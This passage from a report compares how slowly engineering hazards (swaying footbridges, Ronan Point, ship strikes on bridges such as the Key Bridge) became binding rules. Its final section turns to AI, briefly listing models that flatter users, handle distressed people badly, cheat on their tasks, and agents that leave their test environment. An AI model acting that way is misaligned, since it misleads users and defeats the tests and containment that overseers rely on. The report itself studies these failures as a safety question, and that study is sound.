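| 1993 | Toda Park Bridge, Japan | Moved by more than 10 mm with up to 2,000 people on it |
| 1999 | Solférino footbridge, Paris | Swayed at 0.81 Hz soon after it opened |

Two of these bridges are in England, and someone filmed the one in Auckland. The German case appeared in a 1987 handbook on vibrations caused by people and machines, which suggested that the crowd had fallen into step with the bridge and noted that horizontal absorbers had solved the problem. Yozo Fujino and colleagues published their study of the Toda Park Bridge in an international earthquake engineering journal in 1993. A designer who searched for the problem could have found it, but designers had little reason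 to look for something that the standard did not mention and their colleagues had never heard of.

The Paris case came too late to help much. The Solférino footbridge opened in December 1999, when the Millennium Bridge in London was already under construction and six months from opening.

At least one owner seems to have kept a case quiet. Tony Fitzpatrick of Arup, the engineering firm that designed the Millennium Bridge, told a press conference in June 2000 about a Japanese footbridge that had swayed in 1989. According to Bridge design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000), the client was so embarrassed that it forbade the engineers from publicizing their results. The article does not name the bridge, and Arup had an interest in showing that the problem was hard to know about. Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because the German handbook and Fujino's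 paper were both in print.

Fitzpatrick and his colleague Roger Ridsdill Smith gave a broader explanation in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*. Cases of sideways movement had not been widely published, so practicing bridge engineers did not know about the effect, and researchers had not studied it adequately. None of the descriptions that Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith found included a measurement of the force from the walkers, so even a designer who knew all the cases would not have known what force to design for.

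### What the British code checked in 2000

BS 5400, the British bridge standard at the time, had a vibration check for footbridges, but it did not cover crowds or sideways movement. If the bridge's lowest vertical frequency, f, was 5 Hz or less, the designer calculated the vertical acceleration caused by one person walking in time with the bridge. That acceleration had to stay below 0.5√f meters per second squared (m/s²), which is 0.7 m/s² for a 2 Hz bridge.

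In *Introducing the Millennium Bridge*, a statement from the summer of 2000, Arup's design team wrote that it had met and exceeded all applicable codes, but that the codes did not address the movement that occurred. Two separate teams at Arup and another firm, Mott MacDonald, had each analyzed the design. They repeated the work after the opening and found no error that could explain the swaying. All three analyses had left out the same load, so doing the work three times did not protect against the omission.

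Ridsdill Smith accepted that Arup was to blame, but told the trade magazine Building that nobody could have foreseen the problem and that he expected it to lead to a "complete rewriting" of the British standard (*Not with a bang but a wobble*). His claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem is too strong given the published cases, though most good bridge engineers of the time would probably have missed it too.

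### The Millennium Bridge and the crowd tests

The Millennium Bridge is a very flat suspension bridge, with cables that sag only 2.3 meters over a central span of 144 meters. On June 10, 2000, up to 100,000 people crossed it, with as many as 2,000 on the deck at once. The south span swayed at about 0.8 Hz and the center span at about 0.5 and 1.0 Hz. *Crowd-induced lateral bridge vibration* (Carroll, 2013) gives a maximum displacement of around 70 millimeters and accelerations, estimated from video, of 2.0 to 2.5 m/s². People stopped walking and held on to the handrails. The swaying died down when they stopped or the crowd thinned. The owners closed the bridge on June 12.

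Arup commissioned tests in which people walked on moving platforms at Imperial College London and the University of Southampton. It also tested the bridge itself, starting with 100 people in July 2000. Instruments measured how the deck moved, and from this the engineers worked out the force. On average, each walker's sideways force in time with the bridge was proportional to the sideways speed of the deck:

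F = k × V

F is the force in newtons (N), V is the speed in meters per second, and k was about 300 N s/m for frequencies between roughly 0.5 and 1.0 Hz. On a deck that moves sideways at 0.1 meters per second, each walker therefore adds about 30 N, roughly the weight of three liters of water. A force that always pushes in the direction of movement is the opposite of damping, so Arup called the walkers negative dampers.

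In the best-known test, on the north span, the engineers added walkers in stages and told them to keep a pace that matched the span's first sideways mode. The movement grew only slightly until 166 people were walking, on a span that can hold perhaps 700. The movement then increased so suddenly and violently that the engineers stopped the test, at an acceleration of about 0.8 m/s², according to Newland in *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge*.

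A threshold like this makes past experience misleading. A bridge can carry 150 people every day without any sign of trouble and become unusable with 170. Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith warned that a bridge's satisfactory behavior under smaller crowds does not predict how it will behave under a larger one. The threshold may also explain why the earlier cases were rare enough to be forgotten, since most of them happened during an opening ceremony, a demonstration or a festival.

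### How many walkers are too many

The critical number of walkers is the number at which the force they add equals the damping force. For a mode with damping ratio c (damping as a fraction of critical damping, so 1% is 0.01), frequency f and modal mass M, the damping force is 4πcfM times the speed of the deck. Modal mass is the mass that effectively takes part in the movement, which is less than the bridge's total mass because some parts hardly move.

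A walker in the middle of a span feels more movement than one near the end, and a push in the middle also has more effect. Both factors depend on φ, the movement at the walker's position as a fraction of the maximum, so each walker counts in proportion to φ². If μ is the average of φ² over the crowd, N walkers add a force of Nμk times the speed of the deck. Setting Nμk equal to 4πcfM gives:

N = 4πcfM / (μk)

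If a mode has the shape of a sine wave and people spread out evenly along the deck, μ is 0.5, and the formula becomes:

N = 8πcfM / k

Low and Burnton, two Arup engineers, derived the general version from an equation in *The London Millennium Footbridge* (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001), Arup's main paper on the research. The general version doesn't depend on the size of the initial movement, because doubling the movement quadruples both the energy that the walkers put in and the energy that damping removes.

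The Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, which opened in 1864, provides an independent test of the formula. In 2003, crowds returning from a balloon festival made it sway in two modes. *Characterisation of crowd lateral dynamic forcing from full-scale measurements* (White, Alexander and colleagues, 2020) gives the bridge's properties and the number of people at which the swaying began to grow. For the second sideways mode, the formula gives N = 8π × 0.0058 × 0.524 × 691,900 / 300, or about 176 people.

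| | Second sideways mode | Third sideways mode |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.524 Hz | 0.746 Hz |
| Damping ratio | 0.0058 | 0.0068 |
| Modal mass | 691,900 kg | 698,700 kg |
| Critical number by the formula, with k = 300 | 176 | 297 |
| Number at which growth began | 150 | 240 |

This is fairly close for a formula based on tests of a single, very different bridge, but it errs on the unsafe side, since growth began with 15 to 19% fewer people than predicted. A k of 350 to 370 would match the observations. White and colleagues also report that a k of 300 correctly predicted the onset of swaying on the Pedro e Inês footbridge in Portugal, while measurements on a bridge at Singapore's airport fitted the same model with a different k.

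Engineers who use the formula still have to decide how large a crowd to expect. Low and Burnton put the density on the opening day in London at 1.3 to 1.5 people per square meter, and estimate that the force from a crowd peaks at about 1.6 to 1.8, because people in a tighter crowd cannot walk freely. Arup designed the repair for 2.0. For a cycle bridge in Amsterdam, the engineers and the client chose 0.5, because a higher figure would have added disproportionate cost. Choosing a density is like choosing a return period for wind or waves, except that no one has statistics on how often a given bridge will be packed. Carroll questions whether designers should pay for protection against conditions that may occur only on an opening day.

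### The repair and the new rules

Arup could have made the bridge stiffer or given it more damping. Arup believed that walkers could excite any frequency below about 1.3 Hz, and the center span's lowest was 0.49 Hz, so stiffening would have had to raise it almost threefold. Frequency rises with the square root of stiffness, so the span would have needed about nine times the stiffness, and more to offset the mass of the extra steel. That would have ruined the thin profile that won the design competition.

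Arup chose to add damping and installed 37 viscous dampers, which work like a car's shock absorbers, and more than 50 tuned mass dampers, which are weights on springs that absorb movement at a chosen frequency. Most of the tuned mass dampers guard against vertical movement, which had not been a problem. Arup aimed to raise damping in the sideways modes from 1% or less of critical damping to 15–20%. In December 2000, 300 Arup employees walked on the bridge to test a small prototype installation, according to Bridge design & Engineering's *Three hundred test Millennium Bridge solution* (2000).

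On January 30, 2002, 2,000 people crossed the repaired bridge three times at different speeds. Newland reports that the movement was typically less than one-sixth of the agreed limit. The bridge reopened on February 22, more than 20 months after it closed. *Lateral Pedestrian Excitation of Footbridges* (2005) puts the cost of the repair at $7 million.

A written rule followed about a year after the Millennium Bridge opened, but 29 years after the German report. In 2001, the UK Highways Agency's revised loading standard, BD 37/01, required designers to give special consideration to sideways movement if a footbridge had a sideways frequency below 1.5 Hz. The standard served more as a warning than a method, because designers had to agree with the authority on how to calculate the movement. Low and Burnton knew of no basis for the 1.5 Hz figure and considered 1.3 Hz a reasonable general value.

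France's road engineering agency, Sétra, issued guidance in 2006 that drew on tests of the Solférino footbridge. Carroll describes its main criterion as keeping sideways acceleration below 0.1 m/s² so that walkers do not start to synchronize with the bridge. The British annex to the European code on bridge loads followed in 2008 with a stability check based on a bridge's mass and damping. In 2009, AASHTO's guide for pedestrian bridges added a minimum sideways frequency of 1.3 Hz, with a more detailed study for bridges below it. The committees wrote all these texts before researchers agreed on why the bridge had swayed.

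### Walkers need not fall into step

In 2000, Arup attributed the swaying to synchronization. A chance movement of the deck leads a few people to walk in time with it because this feels more comfortable. Their steps then push the deck at its own frequency, the movement grows, and more people join in. The video of the opening day seems to show this, with rows of people rocking from side to side together.

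Four days after the Millennium Bridge opened, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Brian Josephson wrote that the problem had little to do with walking in step and came from people trying to keep their balance. In December 2008, the Royal Society's *Scientist solves first day wobbles for Millennium Bridge* (2008) presented a paper by John Macdonald of the University of Bristol that challenged the synchronization theory. Feldman (2010), in *London bridge's wobble and sway*, pointed out that people walk at about 1 Hz from side to side, while part of the bridge had swayed at 0.5 Hz. Walkers would complete two left-right cycles for each cycle of the deck, so walking in step would not have driven that sway in any simple way. Feldman compared the popular explanation with the resonance story about Tacoma and called the wobble an unresolved problem.

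In 2021, Belykh, Macdonald and colleagues made the most complete case against synchronization. They found little evidence of it on real bridges. On the Toda Park Bridge, video analysis suggested that at most 20% of the crowd had walked in time with the bridge's movement. At Clifton, two modes with different frequencies grew at once, and neither frequency matched the average walking rate. The London video shows people's heads and upper bodies rocking, but anyone standing on a swaying deck rocks with it, so the video does not show that their feet came down together.

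Their explanation starts with two people who put a foot down at the same moment, one leaning left and the other leaning right by the same amount. Their sideways pushes on the deck cancel. If the deck then moves left while both feet stay planted, one person's leg becomes more upright and pushes sideways less, while the other's leans further and pushes more. The stronger push is to the left, the direction the deck is already moving. The same happens in reverse when the deck moves right. On average, the pair adds energy to the sway, even though neither person has changed the timing of their steps.

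The researchers simulated this with three models of walkers, who join the bridge one at a time. In one model walkers cannot change their timing, in another they adjust it slightly, and in the third they synchronize easily. In all three, the bridge became unstable when the walkers' combined negative damping exceeded the bridge's own damping. Walkers who could fall into step did so afterward, in response to the swaying. This usually limited the movement but could make it worse in extreme cases.

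The result is strong evidence that synchronization is not necessary, but the effect depends on how people place their feet to keep their balance. In the simulations, walkers who balance relative to fixed surroundings increase the sway, while those who balance relative to the moving deck can reduce it. Laboratory tests give some support to the first behavior, but nobody knows how many people in a real crowd balance each way. At certain ratios of bridge frequency to walking frequency, the average walker even steadies the bridge.

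### What the early rules got right

Arup repaired the bridge even though its account of the mechanism was wrong, or at least incomplete. Arup's formula depends on a measured relation between force and speed, which holds whether or not people walk in step. The critical number of walkers in the 2021 study has the same form, the bridge's damping divided by the negative damping that an average walker adds. Within the six stages from report to rule, engineers had quantified the hazard before anyone had properly explained it, and that was enough for a useful design check.

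The mistaken theory misled engineers more when they used it to extrapolate beyond their measurements. Arup measured k with people walking at a pace chosen to match the bridge's frequency. This would be the worst case if synchronization were the cause, but in the 2021 simulations the worst case occurred at bridge frequencies 1.1 to 1.3 times the walking frequency. The Clifton crowd walked freely and had a somewhat stronger effect per person than the Arup formula gives.

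Rules for deciding which bridges are safe depend even more on the mechanism. HIVOSS, a set of European guidelines from a research project that ended more than 15 years ago, treats sideways frequencies between 0.5 and 1.2 Hz as critical. If a bridge sways only when people fall into step with it, a bridge with a frequency of 0.4 Hz seems safe, because nobody would slow down that much. Belykh and colleagues warn that such a bridge may need dampers too, and that owners have a financial incentive to argue otherwise.

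The French limit of 0.1 m/s² assumes that walkers have little effect until the bridge's movement reaches a certain size. In 2017, White and colleagues measured the Clifton bridge with up to 151 people on it and found negative damping at low amplitudes and no sign of a threshold, although they call some of their figures uncertain. A designer who assumes that a crowd leaves the damping unchanged could therefore calculate a small acceleration and miss the instability.

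The next generation of European codes may keep the older theory. Czaplewski and Bocian (2025), in *Structural lateral dynamic stability requirements due to pedestrian loading*, report that the proposal largely adopts HIVOSS and a related project, whose load models assume synchronization. It puts these provisions in an informative annex, for use where a country has no rules of its own. Czaplewski and Bocian consider the British annex the most advanced, because it started from a model that does not require synchronization. But it was then adjusted to fit the London measurements, so it may not suit other bridges. The two researchers propose criteria based on how people balance, with allowances for height, weight and other differences between populations.

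Better criteria would still apply mainly to new footbridges. The Auckland Harbour Bridge swayed again under marchers in 2004 and 2022, and the Brooklyn Bridge under crowds in 2003 and 2011. The trust that runs the Clifton bridge now closes it at peak times during the balloon festival, which serves the same purpose as the order to break step. Swaying can be deadly even if the structure holds. In 2010, a packed bridge in Cambodia began to sway and the crowd panicked. Belykh and colleagues put the stampede's death toll at 456.

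New bridges have also had this problem. Squibb Park Bridge in Brooklyn opened in 2013 with a sideways frequency of 0.84 Hz, well below the 1.3 Hz in AASHTO's guide. Its designers had meant it to bounce lightly, but the bouncing and swaying grew until the owner closed it for repairs that cost $2.5 million. It reopened in 2017, but the owner demolished it in 2019 over structural concerns. The owner recovered $1.95 million in a settlement in which the designer did not accept liability.

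## What explains the delay, and cases where rules changed quickly

Rules for rogue waves came late because of disbelief, rules for solar storms because of divided authority, and rules for bridges because engineers lost track of what others had seen. Sociologists, engineers and political scientists have offered more general explanations of why organizations act late on documented hazards. Two more cases help test these explanations. After a London tower block partly collapsed in 1968, Britain had a new rule in about two years. After a ship brought down a Florida bridge in 1980, the United States took 14 years to write a binding rule, and that rule did not cover existing bridges.

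### Warnings that nobody connects

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the British sociologist Barry Turner studied public inquiries into three disasters and found several common causes, including rigid beliefs within institutions, decoy problems that distracted from the real danger, and neglect of complaints from outsiders. He called the years in which such warnings accumulate the incubation period. *Barry Turner*, a paper on his work, quotes his view that so much has gone wrong by the end of this period that "the nature of the last error is relatively unimportant".

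On this account, the delay lasts until someone who doesn't share the usual beliefs puts the warnings together, often in an inquiry after a disaster. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, distinguishes three ways warnings get lost: people fail to recognize a warning because of a blind spot, recognize it but deny the risk, or can't act on it because of how their organization is structured. *On the Edge*, a study of two nuclear power facilities over several years, attributes the neglect of warnings partly to limited resources. A thinly staffed organization should therefore take longer to act.

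### Success and forgotten limits

In 1977, the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker examined 143 structural accidents. Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle* summarizes the pattern they saw in several famous bridge failures. In early examples of a design, some effect hardly matters. Engineers then build larger and lighter versions, and the effect grows until it destroys one of them. By then, designers have forgotten the assumptions behind their method and the limits within which it works.

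The failures came at oddly regular intervals:

| Bridge | Year of failure | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | 1847 | |
| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | 32 |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | 28 |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | 33 |
| Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | 1970 | 30 |

Sibly and Walker suggested that 30 years is long enough for a communication gap to open between generations of engineers, but they offered the timing only as "a point for discussion". In 1993 Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian, used it to forecast another major failure around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables that run straight to the towers. No completed bridge of this type collapsed. In American Scientist (2004), he argued that the swaying footbridges in Paris and London had fulfilled the prediction instead. After a highway bridge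 in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover that this date "might still be in the range". He later excluded that collapse because undersized steel connecting plates had caused it. A forecast this flexible is hard to refute, and five dates picked from a much longer list of accidents are weak evidence of a cycle.

The proposed mechanism is more convincing than the proposed timing. It implies that success lengthens the delay, because each bridge that stands makes an extra check seem less necessary. For example, the government inspector who passed the Dee Bridge in 1846 disliked its design. According to a historian whom Petroski quotes, he practically admitted that he had approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to work. Petroski adds in *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures* (1995) that engineers heeded the lessons of past failures least during periods of great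 technological change.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had repeatedly found that hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. As flights kept returning safely, they came to accept the damage as normal, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. Unlike Sibly and Walker's designers, who had forgotten the danger, these engineers knew about the damage and discussed it. If Vaughan is right, near misses can lengthen the delay, because people count each one as evidence of safety.

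### The push from a disaster and the limits of tests

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden, harmful, fairly rare, and learned about by the public and officials at almost the same time. They give groups that already want a change a chance to press for it. His account suggests that rules change slowly until a visible disaster occurs, and then quickly if someone has a proposal ready.

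John Downer, a sociologist who studies aviation, argues that some accidents reveal facts nobody could reasonably have known beforehand. A test never reproduces every condition of real use, so engineers have to judge which differences matter, and a careful judgment can still be wrong. His argument may excuse the lack of a rule before the first failure, but it does little to explain decades of inaction after a failure is documented.

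### Ronan Point

On May 16, 1968, a tenant on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a 22-story block in London, lit a match to make tea and set off a gas explosion. The blast was fairly small, but it blew out wall panels that held up the floors above, and one corner of the building collapsed. Four people died at once and a fifth died later (Pearson and Delatte, 2005, *Ronan Point Apartment Tower Collapse and its Effect on Building Codes*). The block was barely two months old (London Museum, *Built to fail*).

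Builders had assembled Ronan Point from large concrete panels. British designers checked such buildings against a code called CP114. The Institution of Engineers in Scotland's *Structural design failures* explains that CP114 was written mainly for buildings with beams and columns cast on site, and gave no proper guidance on how to connect panels. Many designers never asked whether the code covered their building. The wind code dated from 1952, when Britain had few tall buildings, and The Concrete Centre's *Ronan Point remembered* notes that it did not allow for the stronger wind higher up.

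This fits Sibly and Walker's idea that engineers extend a method beyond its limits. But the wind code was only 16 years old, so engineers forgot what it was for without a 30-year gap between generations.

The government's committee of inquiry first met two weeks after the collapse and had mostly finished its report by early August. A 1970 amendment to the Building Regulations addressed disproportionate collapse, in which a small accident brings down a large part of a building. It required new buildings of five or more stories to survive the loss of any one structural member without a wider collapse. If a building could not survive the loss of a member, that member had to withstand a pressure of 34 kilonewtons per square meter, about the weight of 3.5 tonnes on each square meter.

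The pressure used in the rule came from estimates of the blast at Ronan Point. The regulators did not have to work out how often gas explodes in tower blocks, because the rule limits the damage from an accident without specifying its probability. Working out that kind of frequency delayed the rules for several of the other hazards. The government also asked councils to check the panel blocks they already owned.

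### Ships and bridges

On May 9, 1980, the freighter *Summit Venture* hit a support of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge during a sudden storm in Tampa Bay, Florida. About 1,200 feet of the bridge fell and 35 people died, according to AASHTO Journal's *NTSB Urges Risk Assessments for 68 U.S. Bridges*. The hazard was already known. A ship had brought down part of the Tasman Bridge in Hobart, Australia, in 1975, and the US Coast Guard had sponsored a study of bridge protection that appeared in 1979.

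The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but cannot make rules, asked the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) in 1981 to develop standards for protecting bridge piers. The NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) describes what followed. FHWA reported that laboratory tests were nearly complete, and in December 1984 the NTSB closed its recommendation as satisfied, although there was still no standard. In 1988, 11 states and FHWA paid for a project to draft one, and AASHTO, the association of state highway officials, adopted it as a guide in 1991. Since 1994, FHWA has required designers of new bridges on the National Highway System to limit the risk of collapse from a ship collision.

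The guide multiplies five quantities to get the annual frequency of collapse, AF:

AF = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

N is the number of ships per year that could hit a pier, PA is the chance that a ship goes off course, PG is the chance that an off-course ship hits the pier, and PC is the chance that the impact makes the bridge collapse. PF adjusts for protection, from 1 for no protection to 0 for complete protection. Engineers calculate AF for each pier and class of ship, then add up the results. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 ships pass each year, 1 in 10,000 goes off course, a tenth of those hit the pier, and a fifth of the hits make the bridge collapse. Without protection, AF is 0.002, or one collapse in 500 years. Barriers that stop half of the off-course ships would lower PF to 0.5 and AF to 0.001.

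AASHTO accepts an annual frequency of collapse (AF) of up to 0.001 for a typical bridge and 0.0001 for one that is critical to the strategic road network. For existing bridges, AASHTO recommended calculating AF but did not require it. FHWA could not require it because it can legally order assessments of existing bridges only for the traffic load they can carry.

Under what this report calls the existing-structure exemption, a new rule applies only to what people build afterward. A good argument for the exemption is that a designer can move a pier out of a ship's path at little cost before construction, whereas the owner of a finished bridge may have to build large barriers in deep water. But bridges last a long time. If owners replaced all bridges at an even pace over 75 years (an invented figure), 56% would still be exempt 33 years after a rule took effect.

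### The Key Bridge

On March 26, 2024, 33 years after the 1991 guide, the containership *Dali* lost power while leaving Baltimore and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The main spans fell, killing six members of a road crew. The bridge had opened in 1977 and was designed to a standard that did not mention ship collisions. Its designers still gave it some protection, with fenders around the main piers and four dolphins, which are freestanding barriers in the water.

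In 1980 the *Blue Nagoya*, a 390-foot containership, lost steering and hit the same pier that the *Dali* later destroyed. The pier's fender stopped the ship, and the pier had only minor damage. The owner rebuilt the fender to its original design. The *Dali* was 984 feet long and about ten times as heavy, and it hit with more than four times the force that the pier could withstand. The danger had grown as Sibly and Walker describe, except that the increase in size was in the ships rather than the bridge.

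NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) quotes minutes from a Baltimore harbor safety committee that discussed the problem for years but had no enforcement power. In March 2006, a state transportation official told the committee that the 1991 guide did not apply because all the bridges in the area were older. A representative of the owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority (MDTA), said the Key Bridge could not withstand a collision with a large ship. Harbor pilots stressed the need for protection. The NTSB found that the discussions led to no action.

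Turner's theory fits only in part. The owner did not act on the pilots' concern, but it had no blind spot, because its representative knew about the weakness and stated it openly. Choo's structural impediment fits better, since the committee had no authority and nobody who did was obliged to act. The *Blue Nagoya* may also have reassured people, as Vaughan would expect, but the minutes give more direct evidence that the exemption explains the delay.

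After the collapse, the NTSB did the calculation that the guide recommends:

| | Annual frequency of collapse | Average time between collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Pier hit by the *Dali* | 0.00143 | 700 years |
| Opposite main pier | 0.00144 | 690 years |
| Whole bridge | 0.0029 | 340 years |
| AASHTO's limit for a critical bridge | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |

The risk was almost 30 times the limit. At that rate, the chance of a collapse during the bridge's 47-year life was about 13%. The true figure is probably lower because ships were smaller in the early decades. The NTSB counted 3,775 passages under the main span in 2023, so the risk was roughly one collapse per 1.3 million passages. A harbor pilot could therefore work a whole career without seeing any sign that the risk was too high.

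The NTSB found that a loose wire on the ship caused the power loss. It listed the bridge's lack of protection as a contributing factor in the collapse, and said MDTA could have reduced the danger if it had assessed the bridge. MDTA blames only the ship's owners and operators and says the bridge complied with its federal permits, according to CBS News. The two claims about the bridge can both be true, since it could meet every binding requirement and still exceed the recommended limit. An assessment would not have guaranteed protection either, because MDTA might have seen a one-in-340 annual risk and decided to spend its money elsewhere.

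### Sixty-eight other bridges

In March 2025, the NTSB urged the 30 owners of 68 other bridges in the same position, across 19 states, to do the calculation. It had started with 176 bridges over waterways used by ocean-going ships. It kept the 95 that opened before 1996, had at least 80 feet of clearance and had piers in the water, then added 6 that belong to the Army Corps of Engineers. Of these 101, 72 had enough ship traffic to matter, and owners had recently assessed 4 of those.

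By November 2025, 13 recipients of that request had finished. Eight reported risks below the limit and five had at least one bridge above it. MDTA's other large crossing, the Chesapeake Bay Bridge, exceeds the limit on both spans. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, counted a dozen bridges above the limit. In July 2026, a consultant's report put the Mackinac Bridge in Michigan below the limit (The Mining Journal's *Report confirms Mackinac Bridge below threshold risk of collapse* (2026)). If all 68 bridges had been as vulnerable as the Key Bridge, the country would have lost one about every five years, which has not happened.

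A written duty does not guarantee action either. Coast Guard rules call for a review of critical waterways at least every five years, but the agency's inquiry after the Key Bridge collapse found that 18 of the 41 port zones it surveyed had no record of such a review since 2015 (Schuler, *Coast Guard Key Bridge Inquiry Finds U.S. Ports Facing Growing Risks*, 2026). The program responsible for the reviews lacked 31% of its staff, which supports the argument in *On the Edge* about limited resources. The Coast Guard plans to announce its response to the inquiry's 20 recommendations in August 2027 (U.S. Coast Guard, *Coast Guard releases report on Ports and Waterways Safety Act Board*, 2026).

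### The cases compared

This table splits each delay at the event that finally prompted action. The last column uses the six stages from report to rule.

| Hazard | First documented case | Triggering event | First binding rule | Delay from first case | Delay from trigger | Stage that held it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme waves, Norwegian platforms | 1826 | *Alexander L. Kielland* disaster, 1980 | 10,000-year wave check, 1994 | 168 years | 14 years | Believed |
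| Rogue waves, ships | 1826 | Draupner wave, 1995 | None specific to rogue waves | 200 years so far | 31 years so far | Quantified |
| Solar storms, US grid | 1940 | Quebec blackout, 1989 | Operating standard, 2014 | 74 years | 25 years | Written |
| Wind on long bridges, Britain | 1836 | Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | BD 49, 1993 | 157 years | 53 years | Explained |
| Swaying footbridges, Britain | 1972 | Millennium Bridge, 2000 | BD 37/01, 2001 | 29 years | 1 year | Believed |
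| Tornadoes, US buildings | By 1951 | Joplin tornado, 2011 | Florida's code, 2023 | Over 70 years | 12.5 years | Quantified |
| Disproportionate collapse, Britain | 1968 | Ronan Point, 1968 | Building Regulations, 1970 | 2 years | 2 years | None |
| Ship collisions, new US bridges | 1975 or earlier | Sunshine Skyway, 1980 | Federal requirement, 1994 | 19 years or more | 14 years | Quantified |
| Ship collisions, existing US bridges | 1975 or earlier | Key Bridge, 2024 | None | 51 years or more so far | 2 years so far | Written |

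The start dates for some delays are debatable. Counting from an 1880 report of a swaying bridge would lengthen one delay from 29 years to 121. Gas explosions in homes were familiar long before Ronan Point, but the rule deals with a collapse that spreads through a building.

Every binding rule in the table followed a conspicuous event, as Birkland's theory suggests, but the deadliest events did not bring the fastest rules. The *Kielland* disaster killed 123 people and the Skyway collapse killed 35, and the rule that followed each took 14 years. Britain had a rule two years after the Ronan Point collapse, which killed five people. Nobody died in the Millennium Bridge incident, and a rule followed one year later.

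In both of the quick cases, a national authority had the power to change the rule and was willing to write a rough one. The footbridge rule told designers to look into sideways movement without giving a method, and the Ronan Point rule did not depend on how often such failures occur. But having a national authority was not enough to make Britain's rule for wind on long bridges arrive quickly, probably because it seemed less urgent once specialists were testing the bridge designs.

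Turner, Sibly and Walker, and Vaughan mainly explain the delay before the triggering event, when people miss, forget or get used to a warning. They say less about the years after it, when everyone knows of the hazard and the delay depends on who has authority and what kind of rule they try to write. Only the exemption for existing structures explains why no one had assessed the Key Bridge 33 years after AASHTO published a method for doing so.

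### The case for waiting

A rule that comes too early may address the wrong mechanism. In the 1930s, engineers added cables to several suspension bridges that moved in the wind. Petroski recounts in American Scientist that they did not understand the movement and could not agree on where the cables should go. A rule requiring a particular arrangement would have been based on a guess.

Responding to the Key Bridge collapse only with a rule against blackouts on ships, because the *Dali* had lost power, would have been a similar mistake. The NTSB checked Coast Guard records from 2002 to 2023 and found 328 bridge strikes by large ocean-going ships. Only 15 reports cited a loss of power or propulsion, while 77 cited a problem with clearance and 69 with maneuvering. The NTSB recommended changes to ships' engineering, but it also concluded that owners have to make bridges less vulnerable whatever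 sends a ship off course. That conclusion is close to Turner's point that the last error matters little.

Early rules can also cost more than they save. Maryland expects replacing the Key Bridge to cost about $5 billion. At the risk the NTSB calculated, the expected loss was about $15 million a year, or $730 million over 50 years, without counting deaths or the closure of the port. Protection for $100 million (an invented price) would have been well worth buying. If a bridge of the same value had a risk exactly at AASHTO's limit, the expected loss over 50 years would be only $25 million, and the same protection would be hard to justify. A rule that forced all 68 bridges to add barriers would have wasted money on those that turned out to be safe enough.

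New duties also compete with old ones. If a port zone can't complete its five-yearly reviews, adding another requirement won't speed them up, and it may displace work on more common accidents.

These are better reasons to delay an expensive fix than to delay finding out whether one is needed. Calculating a bridge's risk costs far less than installing barriers, and owners could have done it at any time after 1991. The NTSB avoided most of the drawbacks of an early rule by asking for an assessment first and a plan only where the risk exceeds the limit.

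### Hazards that came to nothing

Most of the evidence for the theories comes from disasters. Turner read public inquiry reports, and Sibly and Walker studied accidents. Anyone who searches the years before a disaster will probably find a warning that somebody ignored. This creates a selection effect, because few people study the reported hazards that never caused harm.

Suppose engineers report 1,000 unusual hazards, and 10 of them later cause a disaster (invented figures). Ignoring warnings looks reckless when only the disasters are studied, because inquiries find an early warning in all 10 cases. The other 990 warnings came to nothing, and no study includes the committees that set them aside. If a new rule costs $20 million and a disaster costs $1 billion, acting on every report would cost $20 billion to prevent $10 billion of damage. With 50 disasters among the 1,000 reports, the same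 policy would prevent $50 billion of damage. Whether committees are too slow depends heavily on the share of reported hazards that lead to disaster, which can't be estimated from studies of disasters alone.

The NTSB's list is useful because investigators chose the bridges before anyone knew which were dangerous, so the list includes bridges like the Mackinac, which a study of collapses would leave out. But it covers one hazard in one country, and the owners who finished first may not be typical.

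A researcher who counts hazards that came to nothing also has to separate the harmless ones from those that somebody fixed. The cables of several cable-stayed bridges vibrated badly, by as much as 4 feet on China's Dong Ting Lake Bridge, and engineers fitted dampers. Nobody knows whether one of these bridges would have failed without them, so Petroski's forecast of a cable-stayed collapse may not have been the false alarm it looks like.

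Leaving out unfinished cases biases the estimate in the opposite direction, making the delay look shorter than it is. For example, three hazards might first be reported in 2000, with one entering a standard in 2005, another in 2010, and the third still not in a standard in 2026. The average delay for the two finished cases is 7.5 years, but the average for all three is at least 13.7. Medical statisticians handle the same problem with survival analysis, which counts patients who are still alive when a study ends as having lived at least that long. Researchers could treat hazards that have not yet entered a standard in the same way.

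To correct for these effects, researchers would need a register of hazard reports compiled without knowing how they turned out. Each entry would record the report's date, what committees decided and why, what any rule or repair cost, and whether the failure later occurred. Some of this could come from the minutes of standards committees, especially records of rejected proposals, and from confidential reporting schemes such as CROSS for structures and CHIRP for ships. Researchers would also have to check whether reports reach these schemes before a disaster or mostly after one, since CROSS and CHIRP issued a joint alert on bridge strikes in November 2024, eight months after the Key Bridge fell (Soane, MacKenzie and Watkins, 2025, *Risk Mitigation for Bridge Strikes by Large Vessels*).

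## How quickly observed AI failures have become tests

Engineers and regulators took between one and 53 years to write a binding rule after a conspicuous failure drew attention to a hazard. AI developers have added tests within weeks or months of such a failure. Before one occurred, however, documented AI problems also went years without a routine test. Four examples show where the delays occurred: models that flatter their users, chatbots that respond badly to people in mental distress, models that cheat on their tasks, and agents (models that act through software tools) that leave their test environment.

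### What counts as a documented rare failure

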